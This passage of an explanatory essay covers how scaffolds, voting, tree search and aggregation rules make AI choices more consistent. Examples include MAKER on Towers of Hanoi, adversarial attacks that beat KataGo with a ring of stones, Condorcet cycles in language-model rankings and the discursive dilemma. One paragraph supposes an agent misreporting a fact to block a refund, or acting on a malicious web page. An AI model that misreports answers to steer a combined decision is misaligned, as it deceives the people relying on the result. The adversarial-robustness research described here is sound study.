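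*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found many such cases in a different kind of task. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether coding agents' work met each criterion on a list. On about a fifth of the criteria, the model was wrong more often than right. A single judgment on these was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the nine was never correct. The majority vote scored zero partly because the researchers used the same nine judgments to sort the criteria into groups. The 10.5% is more informative because it shows that the model was consistently wrong, not merely unsure.

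### The step that took 18 rounds

The formula for the whole task assumes that every step is equally hard. Early evidence from Hanoi fitted this assumption, since gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same step twice in two test runs on the 10,000 samples. But the full run had a hundred times as many steps, and its errors clustered. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

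MAKER discards such answers and samples again, which Meyerson and colleagues call *red-flagging*. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and went back and forth until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Long answers were too rare for discarding them to change the average error rate much. But confused answers tended to occur on the same steps, so discarding them, along with the badly formatted ones, reduced the number of steps on which both of the first two votes were wrong.

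Red-flagging did not remove every difficult step. Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move that left it in place was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The printed examples of this mistake give the same move but different positions, with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg in one and at the top in the other. Because votes had to match exactly, those for the mistake were split between two candidates, and the right answer eventually won. Later samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common.

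Testing was unlikely to find this step in advance, because a random sample of 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of including any given one. Meyerson and colleagues found no reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest, and acknowledge that one such step can make a long task fail.

A simple program could have settled step 10,241 without a vote, because both wrong positions had a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check missed this because it only confirmed that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists moving a disk that is not on top as a typical error in this puzzle, and uses a short program to reject every illegal move. Such checks can work even where the model is usually wrong. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, a check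 multiplies the odds of a right answer by how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones. A check that accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 100, so at p = 0.4, an answer that passes is right 98.5% of the time.

### A puzzle where voting failed

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells starts with n red checkers, then an empty cell, then n blue checkers, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a winning strategy and the scaffold prompted the model for one move at a time.

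In Checkers Jumping with n = 11, a puzzle of 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 14% of runs with single answers and 76% by voting with a lead of three. At n = 12, which takes 168 moves, it solved none with single answers and 16% by voting. The model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. In Hanoi, its error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step for puzzles of up to 12 disks. Length alone did not determine the result, since GPT-5.2 with voting solved 20% of Checkers Jumping runs at n = 13 and all of them at n = 14.

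The models usually chose the right move and then wrote the new board incorrectly, typically by losing or adding a checker in a long run of the same colour. The disks in Hanoi have numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not try it. If they are right, the success of voting partly depends on how a person chose to write down the problem.

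The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to MAKER, because it used voting without red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging would catch mistakes a model makes confidently. But on the hardest steps they examined, the typical wrong board had one checker too many or too few. A format check that counted the pieces, as MAKER's check counted disks, would discard those answers and might leave the right one in the majority.

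Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context. The scaffold first collects several answers for the next move and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for the next eight moves at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and discards any sequence that conflicts with moves already made. It then settles the disputed move by a vote among the remaining sequences. This helps because a step may be hard for a model only when it comes first in a response. In one case at n = 15, GPT-5.2 got a step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 12 from 16% to 56%, using more than four times as many tokens as voting.

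### Agreement as a warning sign

LEAD looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it can miss a hard step where they all make the same mistake. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers to 70.

Agreement is also a poor guide to correctness in other work. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Majority voting was less likely to be right than a single answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Where the weaker model's answers agreed most, its majority answer was right only 29% of the time. The questions were very hard for such small models, so these results show what can go wrong near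 the limit of a model's ability, where errors are much more common than in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for correlated votes. If the errors of N votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more votes can't raise that number above about 3.3. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make the voters differ, but in the mathematics study, giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy did not help.

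Different models largely made different mistakes in Checkers Jumping, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models. But the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shared many of their errors. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

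### What people supplied

In MAKER, people provided the strategy, the division into steps and the notation for the disks. Given the strategy, each step has exactly one right answer, and the model does not need to know how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose this arrangement to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and they claim success only at carrying it out. The result is strong evidence that a scaffold can make a system behave far more consistently than its model on this kind of task. It is not evidence about preferences, because there may be no right answer for a vote to find.

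Voting is also an expensive way to solve this puzzle. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker (2025) argues that the more important question is whether systems built with language models can play Towers of Hanoi, and that they clearly can. Brooker made the point by asking a coding tool to build the game. A model that writes and runs a short program can produce all million moves without voting. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how far models can go without tools. The experiment matters most for work that people can divide into small steps but cannot turn into ordinary code.

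Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having the model split problems itself, using multiplication as the test. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals, the partial answers and the way to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what the model solved alone. But multiplication problems have one right answer and well-known ways to break them down.

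Dividing a task more finely doesn't always help, even when people design the division. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, compared five ways of dividing the work of deciding how value-added tax applies to a sale. The two broadest divisions produced 49 and 56 wrong results, two intermediate ones produced 34 each, and the finest produced 46. In the finest version, 39 of the 46 failures first appeared in the last step, which had to reconcile the results of all the others.

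Some tasks may not divide at all. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), ordinary software handled so much of several tasks that a model with half a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. The exception was naming a shape from its description, which the researchers could not break down further. The small models named between 67% and 89% of the shapes correctly, while Anthropic's large Opus and Fable models named them all correctly.

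Votes are also hard to count in long tasks without fixed steps, because two agents may reach the same answer by different routes or find different evidence. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore has another agent compare the complete runs and instructs it to "count evidence, not trajectories". A clear result from a tool in one run, such as a web page that gives the answer, should outweigh several runs that reached a different answer by reasoning alone. The final choice then depends on a language model's judgment, as it did with the web applications.

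## Game programs that search around an unreliable evaluator

Voting compares a model's answers to one question asked several times. A game program can also compare a network's answers to related questions. A position in chess or Go is only as good as the positions it can lead to, so the program can check the network's rating of one position against its ratings of the positions that could follow.

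Suppose a network estimates that the player whose turn it is has a 0.7 chance of winning, but only a 0.4 chance after any legal move. These estimates can't all be right, because a player's chance of winning now can't be higher than it will be after the best available move. A gambler who trusted the network would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the player wins, then sell it for 40 cents after the next move, whatever it was. This is a sure loss of the kind the coherence argument describes.

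### Looking ahead

The program can remove the mismatch by looking one move ahead. It replaces the 0.7 with the value of the position's best successor, 0.4. This is called *backing up* a value. But the moves still look equally good, so the program also looks at the opponent's replies and assumes that the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the player.

| Player's move | Network's ratings after the opponent's two possible replies | Backed-up value of the move |
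|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.45 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The program now chooses A and values the original position at 0.5. Every value above the bottom level follows from the values below it, so the gambler's sure loss is gone. The six ratings at the bottom, at the *leaves* of the tree, still come straight from the network. If the 0.5 under move A is wrong, the original position's value is wrong too. Search makes a program's choices consistent with the ratings at the leaves but does not make those ratings correct. The exception is a leaf where the game is over, because the rules determine the result there, much as Lean determined whether a proof in the Fermat project was valid.

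### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has far too many positions for a program to examine every line of play, so *Monte Carlo tree search* examines promising lines more than others. In AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at where to look, and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the program uses these outputs. It runs many *simulations* before each move, and each simulation has three steps.

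1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** It calls the network once on the new position, adds the position to the tree, and stores the network's probabilities for the moves that lead on from it.
3. **Back up.** It adds the network's estimate to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each of their visit counts.

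When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits. It keeps the part of the tree below that move for its next turn, so some of its planning carries over. The score in the first step is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average value so far for the player choosing it, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The total is the number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P and shrinks as N grows. Here is a position with three legal moves after ten simulations, with c = 1 and values written as chances of winning.

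| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The next simulation follows Y. If the network rates the new position at 0.40, Y's average falls to 0.50, but Y still has the highest score. If the averages for X, Y and Z then stayed at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, after 1,600 simulations Y would have about 1,360 visits, X about 220 and Z about 20. The program would play Y, although the network's first guess strongly favoured X. The average over all the simulations would be about 0.48, close to Y's average, however the network first rated the original position.

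A Go network may rate a position and its mirror image differently, even though they are equivalent under the rules. AlphaGo Zero randomly rotates or reflects each position before evaluating it, so averaging also cancels out some of these differences.

### How much the search added

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with and without its search. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion. Adding search, with five seconds per move, raised the rating to 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Elo measures strength, not consistency, so the comparison is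 indirect evidence that search made the play more coherent. But it isolates the effect of search unusually well, because both players used the same network.

The network had already learned a great deal from the search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and after each round the training software adjusted the network to match the moves favored by the search and to predict the winner. The improved network then guided a stronger search. This is an early case of internalization. Even after 40 days and 29 million games, though, most of the program's advantage over earlier versions depended on running the search during play.

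### A chess network that dithered

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They trained it on 15.3 billion move ratings from Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search. The network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without examining any replies. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

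However, the network sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning. The researchers had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so several moves could share the top rating. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to checkmate in five. That choice was harmless by itself. But the network receives only the current position, not its earlier moves, so it could keep switching between winning plans and never complete one. A longer game also gave it more chances to blunder into a draw or a loss.

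These choices had preference coherence, since the network always picked a move with the highest rating. But the network lacked behavioural consistency, because nothing in its ratings favoured finishing what it had started. The researchers made up for this with a rule outside the network. If the top five moves all had ratings above 99%, the program checked the position with Stockfish and played Stockfish's first choice among them. They added another rule for draws by repetition, which the network could not detect without a record of the game. If a move would produce the same position for the third time, the program reset its rating to 50%. This rule checks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still force a repetition.

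Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest that this may be because people resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network time to make mistakes. They also suggest that programs may punish its tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable.

Later work built the fix into the model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model to give its own ratings and then output the move Stockfish preferred. The model learned to choose between moves it rated equally and could finish won games without consulting Stockfish. But another version, trained to write out its own search, played aimlessly again because its new training examples did not include the quickest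 wins. The researchers stopped that version's test games once either side had a decisive advantage.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

An opponent can exploit a network's mistakes even when the network is combined with a strong search. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it through repeated games against a fixed copy.

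The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A simple addition to the scaffold was enough because the mistake always took the same form.

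The second attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, so its success does not depend on playing Go well. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

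More search helped, but slowly. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, it still lost about 97% of games. It lost 82% with a million simulations and 72% with ten million, in samples of 50 games each. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. If the network rates the ring as safe at nearly every leaf, the search passes those ratings up the tree and reaches a consistent but false conclusion. It can correct the mistake only once enough of its lines reach positions where the network rates the ring as in danger. Voting had a similar limit on steps where the model was usually wrong.

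KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each network, and includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

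| Network under attack | Defence | Attacker's win rate, by simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training games start from cyclic positions | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 |
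| KataGo, research version | Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% at 65,536 |
| New Go program | A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table does not rank the defences. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack was easy, but that an attacker could then learn a variation. People find the variations similar and equally easy to avoid. The amount of search sometimes made a large difference. For example, one new attacker beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The result for the vision transformer rules out the older network design as the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play training, in which a program only meets opponents that share its blind spots.

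Search can also fail when nobody is attacking. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on Chomp, a game in which two players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. A computer can work out perfect play for the bars tested, so the researchers could check every move. On square bars, AlphaZero found the perfect move on every winning turn in the games they examined. It matched perfect play 60.9% of the time on a 9 × 10 bar and 47.4% of the time on a 10 × 11 bar. Its play became consistently correct only near the end of a game, when little of the bar was left and a search could more easily reach the final bite.

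### Look-ahead inside the network

Some networks have learned to look ahead without an outside search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. In positions where the network found a single best line, the classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Because the network might contain this information without using it, the researchers also tested for a causal effect and found that activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large influence on the output.

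Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead.

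Such a network can be very strong without outside search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, using one pass through the network per move. But outside search still helps, even when the network looks ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues tested an earlier version of Leela and found that adding 400 simulations per move raised its rating by 440 points over the better of its two search-free versions.

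### Planners around language models

Language models can take over several parts of a game program. Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter chess model only on text records of games. The model tracks the board, lists the legal moves and rates them, while ordinary code runs the tree search. If the model's output is badly formatted, the code marks that branch as one to avoid. The model's estimated rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000.

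The researchers also trained the model to write out a small search tree as text in a single call. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. It then explored its top three moves one step further and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its play improved as it wrote larger trees, so the planning can happen inside the model as well as in an external program.

Both versions needed a model trained specially on games. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model. The model read a game's written rules and records of five playthroughs, then wrote a program that simulated the game. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and the model corrected any errors they found. A tree search, rather than the model, then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in the program.

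This system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. It did so in gin rummy even though the generated program still got at least a fifth of the test moves wrong after 500 calls to the model. The system did well at gin rummy largely because Gemini often failed to give a valid move and forfeited. Newer language models may be harder to beat.

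A simulated game can pass its tests and still lack a rule that decides many real games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) designed a game with a tiebreak rule that decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent ones. A simulation without this rule matched the true rules on every move in its random test games, and on at least 98% of the positions visited by a planner using it. The planner still scored only 40.4% against an opponent using the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides used them.

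Aguilar Martín estimates the danger of such an omission by multiplying the wins it loses per game by the chance that no test game involves the omitted rule. If a random game involves the rule with probability r, the chance that none of N games does is (1 − r)ᴺ. At r = 2.5%, that chance is 78% for ten test games and 8% for 100. If the omission loses about 0.09 wins per game, the expected loss is about 0.07 wins per game after ten test games and 0.007 after 100.

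More test games make someone more likely to notice the fault, but they did not help the language models repair it. The models translated the rules they were given into code and did not work out the missing rule from examples. Completing the written rules worked better. Testing with strong play can also expose a fault that random play misses. In a second game, with hidden information, a deliberately faulty simulation passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a competent planner exposed the error.

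Outside games, search depends even more on the evaluator. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, links how useful tree search is in each field to how reliable the available checks are. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a good evaluator for general conversation. For example, a search over possible replies to a customer's complaint never reaches a final position that can be scored by rules, so the system would have to rely on a model's ratings throughout.

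## Combining model answers that contradict one another

When a system helps a customer choose among three hotels, its scaffold can query the model several times and combine the answers, even though the task has no final position to search toward and may have no right answer to find by voting. Whether the combined choices are coherent depends on how the answers disagree and on the *aggregation rule*, the fixed procedure that turns several outputs into one choice.

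### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose the model ranks hotels A, B and C three times and returns A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is coherent. But if the scaffold takes a majority vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no ranking fits all three results. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same example with three raters. Ramon Llull described the problem in thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and Condorcet formalized it in 1785 as the voting paradox now named after him (Chawla, Thompson and Young, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026).

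Collecting more samples makes a cycle more likely, whereas in the Towers of Hanoi it made the right move more likely. If the model returns each of the three rankings a third of the time, at random, a vote produces a cycle 22% of the time with three samples, 57% with nine and 99.9% with 101. The resulting system would make the same circular choices every day, and a trader could run a money pump on it.

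If one ranking accounts for more than half the samples, it wins every pair, so the result is coherent and no cycle can occur. Asking about each pair in a separate call can also produce a cycle, because the model may draw on a different ranking each time. With the same three rankings and one answer per pair, a cycle appears a third of the time, even without voting.

### Several rankings inside one model

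Chawla and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and under four wordings, labeled the options with random letters, and sampled answers repeatedly.

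They first tested the usual explanation, that a model has one ranking and applies it with random error. If a model gave each item a single score and added independent noise at every comparison, then whenever it picked item 1 over item 2 at least half the time, and item 2 over item 3 at least half the time, it would pick item 1 over item 3 at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They measured how far the real choices fell below this minimum and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets generated from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The result held when they analysed each wording and order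 separately, so differences in wording or order don't explain it.

The effect varied widely in size, with an average excess shortfall of about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Breaking the rule is also a weaker fault than a cycle. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of picking item 1 over item 2, and the same chance of picking item 2 over item 3, but only a 60% chance of picking item 1 over item 3. It breaks the rule, but its majority choices still rank the items in the order 1, 2, 3.

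Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had several coherent rankings. In their mixture model, the AI model draws one ranking at random for each comparison, according to fixed weights, and tends to pick the item that scores higher in that ranking. They summarize the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally.

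| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

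The method allowed at most five rankings. On artificial data it recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five, so the highest counts show little more than that there are many rankings. Four of the 28 fits also converged poorly. The mixture doesn't explain every result either. Gemma 4 31B failed the single-ranking test on the moral dilemmas, yet the mixture model found only one ranking there. Noise that affects several related comparisons at once could cause such failures, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish it from a mixture. Still, when they hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted those choices from the rest, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases.

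This matters to a system that averages, because averaging works best when samples scatter around one answer. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. A ranking that favored children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, and one that favored doctors and executives over them had 26%. A large vote would mostly follow the more common ranking, and its result wouldn't show that the other existed. With DeepSeek-R1 14B on the same dilemmas, no ranking comes close to a majority, so a vote could cycle or produce an order that matches none of them. On factual questions, the rankings seem to reflect lasting confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

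Models can also choose very coherently. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, and found that their choices were transitive or nearly so. The order of the options still affected the choices, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with Chawla and colleagues' results, since it is easier to weigh two numbers consistently than to choose consistently between human lives.

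### Rules that always produce a ranking

Some aggregation rules cannot produce a cycle. A *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option ranked below it in each sample, then ranks the options by their totals. *Kemeny's rule* selects the ranking that reverses the fewest of the samples' pairwise choices. On the samples A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, both rules end in a tie. Each hotel gets three Borda points. Each of the three sampled rankings reverses four pairwise choices, and the other three possible rankings reverse five. The scaffold then needs a tie-break, and if it uses alphabetical order, the system's "preference" for hotel A comes from that order.

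A less even set of samples gives a clear result. Suppose the model returns A-B-C three times, B-C-A twice and C-A-B twice. The majorities still form a cycle, with A beating B by five votes to two, B beating C by five to two, and C beating A by four to three. Borda gives A eight points, B seven and C six. The Kemeny ranking is also A-B-C, which reverses eight of the pairwise choices in the samples, while the next best rankings reverse ten. Both methods place A above C, against the narrowest of the three majorities.

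Now suppose hotel B is full and the scaffold ranks only A and C from the same samples. C wins by four votes to three under either rule. The system would book A if B had a room and C if B was full, and no single ranking fits both bookings. Borda and Kemeny therefore guarantee a coherent ranking of any one list, but not coherent choices across different lists. A scaffold can avoid this inconsistency by ranking all the hotels once and storing the result, much as the coding agents stored their feature list. It must then insert any new hotel without reordering the others, even if fresh samples would reorder them.

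The two rules can also disagree. If three samples rank the hotels A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, hotel A beats each rival by three votes to two, so Kemeny's rule puts it first. Borda's rule gives B seven points and A six, because B never comes last. Kemeny's rule takes far more computation if it is done by checking every ranking, since ten options already have 3.6 million.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some such drawback. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) lists the conditions that no rule can meet all at once when there are at least two voters and at least three options.

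| Condition | What it requires | What a system could do if it gave this up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts any set of rankings | Pass the choice to a person when the samples cycle |
| Unanimity | If every sample puts A above B, so does the result | Use a fixed ranking that ignores the samples |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how the samples order A and B | Use Borda or Kemeny |
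| Non-dictatorship | No single voter always gets its way | Keep the ranking from one call and ignore the rest |
| Transitivity | The result never cycles | Take pairwise majority votes and accept cycles |

The theorem is less of an obstacle to a scaffold than to an election, because repeated calls to one model are not entitled to an equal say as citizens are. A scaffold can therefore reasonably keep one complete ranking and discard the others. The system then loses any accuracy that more samples would have added, and unless it stores the ranking, it may get a different one the next time it asks the model.

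Majority votes can't form a cycle when all the samples judge the options along the same single scale, even if they disagree about the best point on it. For example, if each sample ranks three hotels by how close their prices are to its own ideal price, the middle-priced hotel never comes last. In the cycle at the start of this section, each hotel comes last once.

### Yes-or-no answers with a logical link

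Majority votes can also contradict one another when the questions have right answers. Suppose a shop gives a refund if and only if an item is faulty and the customer returned it in time. A customer-service system asks its model about one case three times.

| Sample | Faulty? | Returned in time? | Refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

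Every sample follows the policy, but the majority answers, taken together, violate it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule for combining judgements can accept every set of consistent judgements, treat all the judges alike, decide every question by the same method, and always return complete and consistent answers.

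Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend this kind of result to numbers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and the product of the two, its gross domestic product (GDP). Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since those for the first two quantities imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion. A scaffold that combined a model's estimates one quantity at a time would have the same problem. Their theorem applies whenever three or more answers can be inconsistent even though any smaller group of them is consistent.

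Dietrich and List consider two of their theorem's conditions more questionable than the rest. The first requires the result to stay the same when another judge comes to accept it, which rules out averaging. The second requires the combined answer to each question to depend only on the answers to that question. Without the second condition, the scaffold in the refund case could take votes on the two facts and apply the policy in ordinary code, which would grant the refund. It could also take a vote only on the refund, which would refuse it. A *distance-based rule*, such as Kemeny's, picks the consistent set of answers that differs least from the samples. In the refund case, it produces a three-way tie between the samples.

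But if answers to one question can affect the result on another, a judge can manipulate the second result by misreporting its answer to the first. Suppose the scaffold votes on the facts, and the second sample comes from an agent that wants to prevent the refund. The agent could report that the item was not faulty, which would change the majority on that question and prevent the refund. Repeated calls to one model have no stake in the outcome, so the danger is greater in a system that combines agents from different companies, or includes one that has read a malicious web page.

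If the questions have true answers, a larger group may remove the contradictions, because true answers are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List prove that the median answers become almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the judges err independently, are equally reliable, and are each less than 50% likely to overestimate and less than 50% likely to underestimate. But Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and samples from one model often share errors. Some questions, such as which hotel to choose, may also have no true answer for the samples to converge on.

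Researchers had built systems to repair such contradictions before agents became common. BeliefBank, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues introduced in 2021, stored a language model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, along with rules that connected them. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, then chose which answers to change by minimizing a total penalty, which was larger for overturning confident answers than doubtful ones. The system also added relevant stored answers to later prompts. Consistency and accuracy both improved without any change to the model. In 2022, ConCoRD used a second model to estimate which answers contradicted each other, so nobody had to write the rules by hand. Solvers of this kind depend on the confidence figures they receive. If a model assigns higher confidence to a false answer than to the true one that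 conflicts with it, the solver will keep the false one.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

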